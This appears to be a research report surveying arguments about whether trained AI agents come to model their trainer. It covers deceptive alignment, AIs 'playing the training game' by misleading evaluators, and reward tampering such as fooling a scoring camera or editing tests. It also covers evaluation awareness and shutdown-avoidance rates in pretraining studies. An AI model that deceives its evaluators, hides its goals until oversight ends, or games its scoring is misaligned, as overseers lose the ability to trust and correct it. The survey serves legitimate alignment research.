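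Cohen expects most advanced agents to differ from the chess player. He argues that useful work usually happens in the real world and that developers will probably build agents on pretrained models of it. He gives a 25 percent chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35 percent of the very advanced agents run by developers who take no special care to avoid the problem. He calls his estimates deliberately optimistic. His reasons, which may be good, concern what future agents will know about the world and have little to do with practice at inferring tasks.

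AdA's displayed goal also affects whether it would learn to model its trainer. Everitt and colleagues ask whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. Cohen rejects one version of this worry, in which an agent that plans with a model of the world tampers with its own reward function. He argues that if the designers supply the function, the agent has no need to learn a model of it, and so won't learn that its actions could change it. AdA's designers supply only a description of the goal, not the full reward function, but this still removes much of the uncertainty that would lead an agent to model where its reward comes from.

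### When people score the tasks

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes a hypothetical company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on many tasks. Alex solves math puzzles, plays chess and StarCraft, writes software, answers questions and gives business advice. Human judgment determines much of its reward, although evaluators may use an automatic score for some tasks.

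In terms of task inference, her argument is that knowing what impresses the people who score its work helps Alex with every task they judge, whereas knowing a chess opening helps only with chess. The more varied the tasks, the more Alex gains from understanding what they share. Cotra (2023), in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, makes the more general point that a model's training process is part of the world, and that understanding it "generally helps with making predictions" about what the model will see. She concludes that there is a "loss gradient" toward situational awareness, meaning that training will reinforce small gains in this knowledge because they reduce the model's errors. This is close to the gradual path that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

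Cotra argues that such a model would come to "play the training game", meaning that it would make its behavior look as good as possible to its evaluators and knowingly disregard what they intended whenever that brought more reward. If the evaluators are wrong and the model knows better, it scores higher by agreeing with them. For example, she imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s and Alex discovering that the Earth goes around the sun. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if training contained no case in which Alex could see that deceit would earn more. When Cotra says that training gives Alex an incentive to play the training game, she means only that doing so would earn more reward. She treats whether training would find this behavior as a separate question, though she believes it would.

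A shared group of scorers doesn't by itself give Alex a reason to model them. Suppose all of Magma's evaluators prefer long answers. The outer loop can make Alex's answers longer without Alex representing the evaluators, just as the grasping robot learned to fool its viewers without having to represent the camera. Modeling the evaluators helps when they differ and Alex can tell them apart. If chemists prefer short answers and managers long ones, and the wording of a question reveals who asked it, Alex can get more reward by working out who will judge the answer. The evaluator is then part of the hidden task w, and modeling the evaluator is a case of task inference.

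Even here, Alex could use only two categories, "short-answer questions" and "long-answer questions", without any concept of a person. It would need a richer model to predict how an evaluator will react to something new, such as an unfamiliar argument or a mistake that only an expert would notice. Cotra's tasks would constantly require such predictions, which are never needed in mazes or slot machines with a fixed scoring program.

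The rest of Alex's knowledge comes from other sources. Before any reinforcement learning, Alex learns to predict text and video and to imitate what people do at a computer. It reads about as well as a smart human and works on machine learning research, and its evaluators are likely to tell it outright that it is a model in training. Cotra expects that a fact like "I am a machine learning model" would be as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall. That seems right given her premises, but under those premises Alex has the concepts from the start. She also thinks a model this intelligent would find subtler clues even if Magma removed the obvious ones, but that claim depends on Alex already being capable of scientific research.

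One of Cotra's comparisons better supports the view that language isn't needed. She places dogs partway along a spectrum of situational awareness, because they seem to grasp that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Such a dog has a model of its evaluator that it didn't get from reading. But AdA never encounters its evaluator, while a dog lives with the people who reward and scold it and can watch where they look.

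### How far each argument reaches

The table compares the three arguments on the five things an agent might infer. "Assumed" means the authors take the knowledge for granted or build it into their scenario.

| What the agent would know | Hubinger and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The rules of the world | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| 2. What earns reward | Argued: each piece of knowledge raises the score | Argued: new games require it | Argued: it helps on every task |
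| 3. How the reward comes about | Not treated separately | Argued, for agents that model the real world and can experiment cheaply | Argued, for models with human evaluators |
| 4. That reward changes the future policy | Suggested: an agent could learn it like any other regularity | Not needed | Assumed, from knowledge of machine learning |
| 5. That the agent is such a policy, in training now | Suggested, for much more advanced agents | Not needed | Argued, from pretraining, reading and what evaluators tell the model |

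The case that task inference alone leads to modeling the trainer is weakest at the fourth row, knowledge of what weight updates do. Cohen and colleagues' argument doesn't need this knowledge, and Cotra's model can get it by reading. Only Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn it without reading about it, and their gradual path doesn't clearly extend that far. Each step on that path has to raise the score. Knowing that households like fish raises it right away, and knowing how the score is produced can raise it if the agent can influence the equipment. But in the basic meta-RL objective, the outer loop adds up rewards within one episode and changes the weights only afterwards, so a cook gains nothing this week from foreseeing how this week's scores will change next week's cook.

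Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that could benefit from this knowledge. It treats the policies that follow each update as its successors, learns how updates affect them, and tries to increase the total return over many episodes. This agent already has an objective that extends across updates, the first of their three conditions. Training would have to produce that objective in some other way, for example by letting what the cook does in one kitchen determine what it finds in the next.

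## The view that such training gives no reason to model the trainer

People who doubt that task inference leads to modeling the trainer can point to AdA, which was trained in XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D world. One fixed program scores every task by checking whether the displayed goal holds, and no action inside the simulation can change that program. The simulator resets the world after each trial, and AdA loses its memory after each episode. AdA could therefore become excellent at working out new tasks and still score no higher for knowing that something sets the tasks, scores them and changes its weights.

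### What training can reinforce

AdA's behavior does have effects beyond the episode. It determines how the weights change and influences which tasks come next. One version of the training described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks, selected mainly by how far off AdA's running estimates of its future reward are in the last trial. AdA trains on tasks from this archive, and tasks it has mastered tend to drop out. An agent that understood this could keep a high-reward task in the archive by playing it erratically.

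The outer loop gives an action no credit for its effects on later episodes. It makes an action more likely when the reward that follows in the same episode is better than expected. Suppose AdA plays badly in one episode and gets an easier task in the next as a result. The reward from the easier task reinforces what AdA does in that task. The bad play becomes less likely because little reward followed it in its own episode. Likewise, an action gets no credit for changing the weights in a way that would increase reward in later episodes.

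*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a 2026 post about systems that already pursue reward, applies this reasoning to deliberate interference, such as trying to influence an evaluator, shift the mix of later tasks or leave clues for later episodes. Each attempt uses actions in the current episode, which lowers the score that training responds to, even if later scores rise. Population-based training (PBT), which copies whole learners that have done well, can be an exception, but DeepMind did not use it for AdA.

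AdA's two-player training comes a little closer to exposing the agent to its own history. Every 500 million frames, the team added a saved copy of the learning agent to the pool of partners, so the agent could play with earlier versions of itself. Working out how a partner behaves helps the agent, but once it can predict the partner's moves, identifying the partner as its former self brings no further benefit.

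### The three conditions applied to AdA

Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for deceptive alignment give a more detailed test. The agent must have an objective that extends across weight updates, model the selection pressure on itself, and expect that pressure to end.

Nothing suggests that AdA has an objective extending across updates. It isn't even clear that AdA gives up reward in one trial to earn more in the next. AdA can see how many trials an episode will have, so its team compared first-trial scores in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. An agent that sacrificed early reward to learn more would score lower in the first of eight trials, but the scores were almost the same. The team suggests that extra exploration may not be worthwhile in these tasks, or that training may discourage it by counting every trial's reward and discounting later ones. AdA had also trained on episodes of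 at most six trials. The test therefore doesn't show that AdA ignores later trials, and AdA clearly uses what it learned in earlier trials in later ones. But the test provides no evidence that AdA seeks reward beyond the end of an episode.

AdA meets at most half of the second condition. It has a good deal of information about the base objective, since it observes the goal and receives reward only when the goal holds. It is also trained to predict its rewards up to four steps ahead. The network could make these predictions perfectly without representing any selection. It could learn, for instance, that reward comes while a certain cube is near a certain sphere without representing the program that checks this or the procedure that then changes the weights.

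The third condition concerns when the threat of modification ends. Training ends, but AdA cannot tell when. Its inputs are the image, the goal, what it is holding, the trial and time, the visible rules, its last action and its last reward. None of these indicates whether a weight update will follow. The single-player version trained for 100 billion steps in episodes of at most 1,800 steps, so an agent that hid its objective until training ended would have to hide it for millions of episodes, with no memory of earlier ones.

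Adding more XLand games wouldn't change these answers, because the scoring program, the memory reset and the update procedure are the same in every game.

### When checking the scorer pays

A calculation of this report's own shows what would have to vary. A robot cook prepares H dinners in one kitchen, where a camera scores it by counting empty plates. Ordinary cooking earns 0.9 points a dinner. The cook could instead hold a photograph of empty plates in front of the camera. This earns 1 point if the camera is within reach and 0 if it isn't, because the cook has served nothing. The camera is within reach in a fraction q of kitchens. The kitchens otherwise look alike, but a single try reveals whether the camera is within reach.

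If the cook tries the photograph at the first dinner and it works, the cook gains 0.1 points at each of the H dinners. If it fails, the cook loses 0.9 points once and goes back to cooking. Trying therefore pays on average if

q × 0.1H > (1 − q) × 0.9, which is the same as q > 0.9 / (0.1H + 0.9)

For 10 dinners the threshold is about 0.47, and for 100 it is about 0.08. With 1,800 steps, the length of AdA's longest training episodes, it would be about 0.005. So checking is worthwhile in an episode that long even if only one task in 200 has an exposed scorer. But if q is zero, as in XLand, checking is never worthwhile, however long the episode.

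The table gives the expected points over 100 dinners. The last column compares trying once with the better of the two fixed habits.

| Fraction of kitchens with the camera in reach (q) | Always cook | Always use the photograph | Try once, then do what pays | Gain from trying once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 89.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 5 | 89.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 90.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 50 | 94.6 | 4.6 |
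| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 98.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gain disappears again when the camera is within reach in every kitchen. Taking the photograph then works everywhere, so training can make it a fixed habit, and the cook has nothing to find out. An answer in the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) makes the same point about evolution, that genes can hardwire a behavior that is the same in every lifetime, so no animal has to learn it. OpenAI's grasping robot may have learned a fixed habit of this kind.

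Training therefore rewards inference about the evaluator only if the evaluator varies from task to task in a way that affects what the agent should do. Even then, the agent may not need to represent the evaluator. A cook could treat the choice like a slot machine with two levers, trying the photograph once and continuing to use it if it scores well, without any notion of a camera. A notion of scoring equipment becomes useful when the equipment differs between kitchens, with a camera in one, a scale under the plates in another and a guest with a form in a third. A cook that understood what these have in common could work out what to try in a kitchen with a new device.

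That would be knowledge of how the reward comes about, the third of the five things an agent might infer. Whatever the value of q in this calculation, the agent gains no points from the fourth, knowledge that reward changes the future policy, because all the points come from one kitchen.

The threshold also describes the best policy, which training may not find. If a cook never happens to hold anything in front of the camera, training has no success to reinforce. In a simple model from Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the solution that training reaches can depend on the strategies the system explores first.

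### Turner's argument about reward

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. At that moment the network is probably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the update strengthens those computations and doesn't add a thought about reward. Turner imagines someone asking why an early agent wouldn't think "putting trash away leads to reward" and have that thought reinforced. He replies by asking why, if the room is blue, the agent wouldn't think "putting trash away leads to the wall being blue". The robot can do the job without either thought.

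Turner argues that training selects for pursuing whatever always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward itself. This answers the common objection that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. In XLand, reward and the displayed goal coincide in every task by design, so training there cannot favor an agent that pursues reward over an equally skilled one that pursues the displayed goal.

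Turner's main claim is about what an agent wants, and an agent may know about its trainer without wanting reward. He readily supposes that the trash robot learns what the button does, but he expects the robot to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care less about trash. The essay supports only a narrower conclusion about modeling the trainer, which is that reward doesn't by itself give an agent the concept of a trainer. The trash robot could get that concept by watching the person and the button, but AdA's world contains neither.

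In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which strengthen successful actions without learning to predict the environment. AdA's team calls its algorithm model-based because it learns to predict rewards, so AdA falls outside that limit. Turner had written that he expected the main lessons to carry over to model-based systems, though the algorithm could affect which values an agent acquires.

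The main reply, in *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, is that meta-learning undermines the argument even within Turner's limit. A network with no inputs that has learned to pull the left of two levers will keep pulling it forever if someone swaps the payouts and freezes the weights. A network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input can switch to the right lever after perhaps five failures, with its weights still frozen. The paper concludes that a training algorithm with no notion of pursuing reward has produced an inner algorithm that does pursue it.

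The example shows that one cannot tell what a policy pursues from the outer loop's algorithm alone. It's less clear that the network with memory pursues reward, because the reply also gives a one-line rule that could replace it: repeat the last action if past rewards add up to more than five, and otherwise switch. That rule follows the reward without representing where it comes from. The example therefore involves only the second kind of knowledge, what earns reward. The reply adds that a network with an input showing which lever gives reward would learn to use it and could switch without a single failure. AdA's displayed goal is an input of this kind, and it gives AdA even less reason to investigate the source of its reward.

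### Wheaton's argument about gradient descent

In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues from how gradient descent works. Gradient descent, the usual form of the outer loop's local search, adjusts the weights to improve performance on the current batch of data. Wheaton argues that deceptive alignment requires goal-directed behavior, goals that extend across episodes, an understanding of the base goal, and situational awareness.

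Goals that extend across episodes are hard to produce this way. An agent that gives up reward now for reward in a later episode does worse on the current batch, so gradient descent should discourage this behavior. A slightly longer horizon doesn't help either, because it distracts the agent from immediate reward but is too short to make deceiving the trainer until training ends worthwhile. Wheaton says that if the designers rewarded an agent for what happened in another episode, they would in effect have made the current episode longer.

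A related problem is that situational awareness helps an agent deceive only if the agent already has long-term goals, and long-term goals lead to deception only if the agent is already aware of its situation. If both are missing, adding just one brings no benefit, so a local search would not favor it. Wheaton makes this argument about language models learning to predict text, but it fits AdA well, because knowing about its training would not help AdA with anything besides deception.

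Another of Wheaton's arguments doesn't apply to agents like AdA. He expects a language model to understand what its trainers want before it forms strong goals of its own, so that training can direct it straight at the intended goal. The argument relies on concepts the model has already learned from large amounts of data, and Wheaton says it may not hold for AI that operates robots. His estimate of less than 1 percent is for future transformative AI, not agents like AdA.

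Hubinger argues nearly the opposite in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, claiming that deceptive alignment is the default outcome. The most relevant reply to Wheaton draws on Cotra's argument that situational awareness improves a model's predictions and scores. It can do this even if the model has no reason to deceive, so a model that later acquired long-term goals could already have this knowledge. Wheaton's argument that the two properties block each other therefore depends on the environment. It holds in XLand, where knowledge of training has no other use, but is doubtful for a model that is trained on varied tasks and told about its situation. The reply doesn't explain where goals that extend across episodes would come from.

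### Where the case weakens

The first difficulty arises when many different graders score the tasks. Turner concedes that in a broad curriculum, every task might reinforce thoughts about reward, while the skills for solving mazes or writing sonnets are reinforced only by their own tasks. He adds that training would select just as strongly for agents that simply did the tasks.

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns this possibility into a mathematical toy model. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the reward or doesn't, and skill at each approach rises with practice toward the same ceiling. Training shifts attempts toward the approach that currently earns more reward, and part of what the system learns in one environment carries over to others. If reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills, adding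 environments makes it more likely to take over. Enough added environments can make up for such reasoning being very rare at first.

The post's author calls some of the model's assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test it. The model concerns which style of reasoning spreads over the course of training, while the camera calculation concerns what helps within one episode. Both require thinking about the scorer to bring some benefit, which XLand's variety doesn't obviously provide. The skill that helps in all its games is reading the goal and working out how to reach it, which requires no thought about the scorer. A commenter on the post similarly notes that arithmetic is useful in many environments but isn't reward-seeking.

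An agent whose memory lasted across training updates might notice that it takes an action less often after that action scores badly. This would be evidence that reward changes its future policy, which AdA never gets. Even then, training would reward the agent for using this evidence only if doing so raised its score within some episode, or if the designers counted rewards across updates.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* discusses systems whose episodes interact in this way, such as several copies of a model working on the same code. It points out that interaction can also work against long-term aims, since a copy scored on its own part loses reward if it neglects that part to help another. Assuming that a near-future system pursues reward, the post tentatively gives a 55 percent chance that it cares only about the current episode and a 45 percent chance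 that it looks beyond it. The post draws partly on ideas about identity that language models learn from text.

A system might even use weight updates in place of memory. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* describes how a network without memory could come to do this if training continued through many swaps of the two levers. Its weights might settle where a fixed number of updates makes it change levers at the right time. This is speculation, but such a network would depend on how its trainer works without representing the trainer.

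Environments that contain the scoring code weaken the case most directly, because they make q greater than zero. When an agent writes software, it may be able to read or change the tests that score it, and this may vary from task to task. The agent would then have to tell the score that training uses from other numbers. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* distinguishes changing a reward in the log files from changing the reward that training uses. Only the second would make training reinforce the interference.

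An agent that sees its reward during the episode could find the right number by trial and error. An agent that doesn't see its reward can't learn from its attempts, so to adapt to a new scoring program it would have to read the code and work out which number the program will report. That would require a real model of the evaluator.

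## The view that human text supplies the missing concepts

An agent that reads scoring code to find out which number determines its score needs to know what a test is, what a log file is and how the two differ. AdA has no way to learn this, whereas a language model has usually been trained on a lot of code.

People who hold the third view think this difference matters more than skill at task inference, and doubt that more games would make up for it. On this view, a model uses task inference only to work out from the evidence whether what it has read about training applies to its present situation.

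### Knowing about training and knowing that one is in it

Carlsmith separates self-locating information, such as who is training a model and on what reward, from general information about the world, such as how machine learning works. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an example in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Likewise, a robot cook could memorize the manufacturer's training manual without ever connecting it to the roast it is cooking.

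Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that even somewhat-better-than-human models will have the general information. Internet text contains plenty about machine learning, and developers don't normally remove it. Hiding it would also become harder as models improve, because a better model can use the remaining text to infer more of what was removed.

Carlsmith is less sure about self-locating information. A model that learns to predict text is predicting what other people wrote, so it may have little reason to form any idea of itself. He imagines a sentence stating that its reader is a language model being trained at OpenAI on a particular server. Any company's model might read that sentence, and he says it is unclear what such a model should conclude from it. A model can learn the concept of a trainer from text, but it needs other evidence to learn which trainer is its own.

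Developers often provide that evidence in later training, when they teach a model to say which company made it. Berglund and colleagues note that this stage rewards accurate statements about the model, though they question how many new concepts it adds. Carlsmith considers whether a model might merely memorize such statements as the expected answers, but he is wary of relying on this explanation if the model also uses the information coherently elsewhere.

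A model can have general knowledge about AI without applying it to itself. In one experiment in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a partly trained model wrote diary entries as a fictional AI, and 12 of 25 had AI content. When it wrote as itself, only 1 of 25 entries contained any AI vocabulary. It may simply have imitated the diaries it learned from, which people wrote. Imitation would also explain the phrase "As an AI language model", which is just as typical of assistant transcripts, so neither the diary nor the phrase is good evidence of what the model takes itself to be. A more informative test would be whether the model uses the fact that it is an AI when nobody has raised the subject.

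Carlsmith expects many jobs to require self-locating information anyway. A robot butler must know where its body is, what time it is and which tasks it can manage. An assistant that handles someone's email needs much of the same knowledge, and if it has live internet access, it can read about the company that trains it. Coding may require less. Memory may matter too. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) proposes that a model without episodic memory (a record of particular events it has been through) can have only a very limited form of situational awareness. AdA has a memory of this kind within an episode, but it lacks the concepts to interpret what it remembers as training.

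It is also unclear how much self-locating information scheming requires. Carlsmith suggests that a model could decide that, whoever it is and whatever the year, it will serve its goals best by scoring well now and gaining power later. One reader asked which score it would aim for, since many AI systems are in training on many different signals. Even to aim at the signals that AI systems receive, the model would have to identify itself as an AI system. Carlsmith agreed that the model would need some conception of its type of training signal, and that a more accurate one would help it score better, but it wouldn't need to know which server it runs on. An agent could therefore infer the last of the five things, that it is itself a policy in training now, more or less precisely, and a rough version might be enough for scheming.

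### Acting on facts that the prompt leaves out

Stored knowledge about training affects what a model does only if the model recalls it at the right moment. Berglund and colleagues studied out-of-context reasoning, their term for the ability to recall and use facts learned in training that the prompt does not mention.

The researchers invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark replies to a country's name with its calling code. The researchers trained GPT-3, now a very old model, on descriptions of the chatbots but no examples of their answers. They then tested it on 100 questions per chatbot, using prompts that named the chatbot but not its task. To reply as Pangolin, the model had to recall a description and act on it without writing out any reasoning first.

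When the training data repeated each description 300 times in the same words, the model stored the facts but could not act on them. With 300 paraphrases of each description it could, and larger models did better. Without any of this training, the largest GPT-3 model scored 2 percent. In a harder version, the prompt identified the chatbot only by the company that made it, so the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". It succeeded only some of the time. Human writing about AI training also varies in wording, since papers, code, encyclopedia articles and social media posts describe the same procedures in different ways.

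*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in models trained from scratch. The researchers added synthetic documents about AI systems to the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models. These included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose well. The researchers then asked the models to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding a shutdown. Training on the documents reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, even though the documents did not appear in the prompts. The rate fell from 40 to 6 percent on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

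These models used what they had read about AIs to play the role of an AI, but the researchers had assigned them that role with prompts such as "You are an AI assistant". The experiment therefore shows how general information can shape a model's behavior once someone has supplied the self-locating information, in this case that the model is an AI assistant.

In-context task inference works from different material. AdA finds out what a yellow sphere does by watching one in the current episode. Its weights hold skills and expectations about such worlds, but no written descriptions of them. A language model can use both sources, and Bayes' rule shows how they fit together. Suppose that, because of what it has read, a model starts with a probability of 0.01 that its current conversation is a safety test. It then notices a detail that is 50 times as common in tests as in ordinary use. The probability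 rises to

(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.34

and a second, independent detail of the same strength takes it to about 0.96. With a prior of zero, no number of such details would have helped. On this account, text supplies the hypothesis and task inference supplies the evidence for it. Language models trained by reinforcement do sometimes reason about graders outside the scenario they have been given, which researchers call metagaming.

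*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six openly available models from four families, all of which distinguish evaluation from deployment internally at some layers. One would expect this result if the models infer whether they are being tested, but also if test questions simply have a recognizable style.

### A use for knowing how one's data was prepared

Berglund and colleagues are unsure whether situational awareness would help a model predict the next word. Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, has described a scenario where it would. Developers often delete duplicated passages from training text. Suppose they delete any passage that repeats five words in a row from an earlier one, and the model has already seen "the cook salted the soup". When it later sees "the cook salted the", the next word can't be "soup", because the developers would have deleted that passage.

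If the training text also contains a description of this procedure, a model that can recall the description and follow it as an instruction will predict slightly better. The outer loop then reinforces the habit of checking for repeats. The same habit could later help the model tell training from use, because exact repeats would occur in use but never in training. The model doesn't need a long-term goal for this to happen. The scenario is a concrete case of Cotra's claim that training reinforces small gains in a model's knowledge of its own situation.

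Pfau calls some of his assumptions artificial and doesn't expect any real system to meet them exactly. One is that the model remembers word sequences from earlier in training. A model could also learn the rule "don't finish a repeated phrase the same way" from the statistics of the text, without reading about the procedure or knowing that someone had prepared its data. Reading a description of the procedure makes the rule easier to learn, but it is the rule that improves the predictions.

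### Raising agents in worlds without computers

If dangerous knowledge comes from human text, developers could try to withhold it. Jake Cannell proposes this in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. Agents would grow up in simulated low-tech worlds, perhaps with magic in place of technology, and would lack even the words for "computation" and "simulation". The most successful agent might eventually have to choose between giving up its life to resurrect all the others and keeping permanent power at their expense. Human judges would rate its conduct, but the agents would never receive these ratings as reward or information.

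Testing an agent that doesn't know about its judges should give an honest result, because the agent can't behave well just to impress them. Cannell argues that even a very capable mind absorbs only the patterns of the world it observes. He imagines raising a genius such as Einstein in a village around 400 BCE. The child might at best become a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer. XLand already resembles a world that limits what an agent can learn in this way.

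Cannell estimates that a developer who needs N training runs to find a good design inside the simulation would need one more to train the final system outside it. This doubles the training cost for a developer who would otherwise have trained only once. An agent trained in the simulation also has no knowledge of the modern world, so it has little commercial value.

Cannell's simulations are meant to evaluate designs more than individual agents, and the final system would learn from ordinary data, including everything the simulations left out. The test is therefore informative only if a design that produces kind agents when they don't know about their training also does so when they do, and a schemer is an agent whose behavior depends on that knowledge.

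Critics have also doubted that the agents' ignorance would last. One argued that an advanced AI could easily guess that its world is a computation running inside another. Cannell replied that his agents wouldn't have the words for even the precursors of that idea. Another critic thought that if the developers changed an agent's goals, it might notice the change in its own behavior, and nobody could predict what it would infer. A restricted vocabulary is less of an answer to this second objection, because an agent with a lasting memory could notice that it acts differently from before without any concept of a computer. It would then have begun to learn the fourth of the five things, that something changes its policy.

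Cannell worries more about religion. If agents believed that life is a test with rewards in an afterlife, they would have a reason to behave well whatever they valued, and the judges would learn little about their values. He notes that human societies have repeatedly arrived at such beliefs, and that the peoples of Mesoamerica seem to have done so independently of Europe and Asia. He suggests designing worlds whose belief systems don't include judgment after death, or whose gods judge by rules that have nothing to do with kindness. Confucianism and some Greek philosophy give him hope that this is possible.

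These religions pose a difficulty for the third view, because people conceived of an unseen evaluator without reading about machine learning. But they had language and lived among parents and rulers who watched and punished them. They also arrived at only the general idea of a judge, and the religions disagreed about what the judge rewards. Cannell notes that in the Aztec religion, for example, people who died by lightning or drowning went to a special paradise. A system trying to score well in its own training needs more accurate information than that, and text about AI contains it.

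### Taking AI out of the training text

Language models can't learn from human writing while confined to a fictional world, but developers can restrict their training text, for example to what was written before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers to write about.

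Models trained on this old text could still make some inferences without the relevant concept. After seeing a few example Python functions in the prompt, they could write some very simple programs. All the correct ones were single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models with the same design trained on the web did far better.

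The filter for anachronisms also missed some text, so talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. During later training, Levine and colleagues used a current model, Claude, to judge talkie's answers, and a smaller version of talkie ended up writing in lists, like an internet article. Claude's judgments changed the model's style, but that doesn't mean the model had any concept of a judge.

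The other way is to filter by subject. Tice and colleagues did this in the study where they also added synthetic documents. Their filter flagged 9.3 percent of the main training text for discussing AI or mentioning intelligent nonhuman entities in a negative light, and they replaced those documents with others. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant. They wrote synthetic documents only for the first set of questions.

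| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Removing the text made misaligned choices less common, so what models read about AI does affect how they act as AIs. This supports the third view only indirectly, because the study measured misalignment and not situational awareness. The filter left basic knowledge of AI in place, and the prompts told every model that it was an AI. The filtered models may have known just as much about their own position but chosen differently because they had read fewer stories about AIs that resist shutdown. The later training used example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. It did not include reinforcement learning in which a model tries actions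 and might discover how a program scores them.

Filtering also can't control what a model learns after training. Researchers who removed text on biological threats from the training data of similar models found that the models lacked the knowledge but could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. A model that had never read about training runs could presumably learn about them the same way, from a web search or a user.

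To test the third view directly, researchers would have to remove the technical literature on machine learning, as well as the stories, from the training text and then measure situational awareness. They could train a filtered and an unfiltered model by reinforcement on tasks with different scoring programs, without telling either model what it is. If only the unfiltered model adjusted to a new scoring program before receiving any reward from it, the text would have supplied something that practice did not. If the filtered model eventually did the same, practice would have been enough to produce a model of the evaluator. Researchers would still have to test whether the filtered model also represented the scores as changing its weights.

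## Learners without language that exploited how they were trained or tested

Some learners never trained on human text have come to exploit features of their own training or testing. They can't have read about either, so the behavior must come from practice or selection. In each case, the learner may have represented the feature it exploited, or training may have kept a behavior that happened to score well.

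### A game against one's past self

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning what its readers like or by changing its readers, for instance by driving away the ones who are hard to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what leads a learner to change its circumstances this way when its designers only want good predictions.

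One study reduced the problem to a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its past self. At each step the learner cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0.

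Krueger and colleagues wanted the learners to defect. In this game, a learner defects if it responds only to its present reward, and such a learner has no reason to manipulate its future circumstances. The researchers trained the learners with REINFORCE, a simple method that strengthens actions according to the reward that follows, and counted only the reward from the same step. The learners almost always defected.

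The researchers then added PBT as another outer loop around this training. Populations of 10, 100 or 1,000 learners played separate copies of the game. At regular intervals, PBT replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, judging each learner only by its latest reward. It also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, although the rewards were the same as before. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give PBT more chances to copy it.

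The policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. The learner observes nothing, not even its own last move, so it cannot represent its past self, the population or the copying. An observer who saw only its moves might still credit it with foresight, because it gives up reward now for more reward after its next update.

If the learner had a memory and its training counted later rewards, the link between one move and the next reward would be an ordinary rule of its environment. Cooperation counts as exploiting the training here only because the designers had tried to make the learner indifferent to the next reward.

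### How selection came to favor cooperation

Krueger and colleagues suspected that PBT optimizes reward over more steps than the training inside it does. Over an interval of several steps, a learner's last reward depends partly on its own earlier moves, so PBT can favor learners whose earlier moves raised that reward. To test this, they replaced PBT with a second use of REINFORCE, which adjusted the policy to increase the total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, because only then did the total include the benefit of cooperating.

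That can't be the whole explanation, because PBT produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. The researchers' other explanation is that a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, so it tends to be in the better row of the reward table. They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. They describe the first two steps below, and the later ones follow from the same rules.

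| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | What PBT does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (defects) | 0 | 0 | Copies learner 1 over learner 2 |
| 2 | −0.5 (defects) | 0.5 (defects) | 0 | Copies learner 2 over learner 1, which changes nothing |
| 3 | −0.5 (defects) | −0.5 (defects) | 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 (defects) | 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 again |
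| 5 | 0 | −0.5 (defects) | 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2 |

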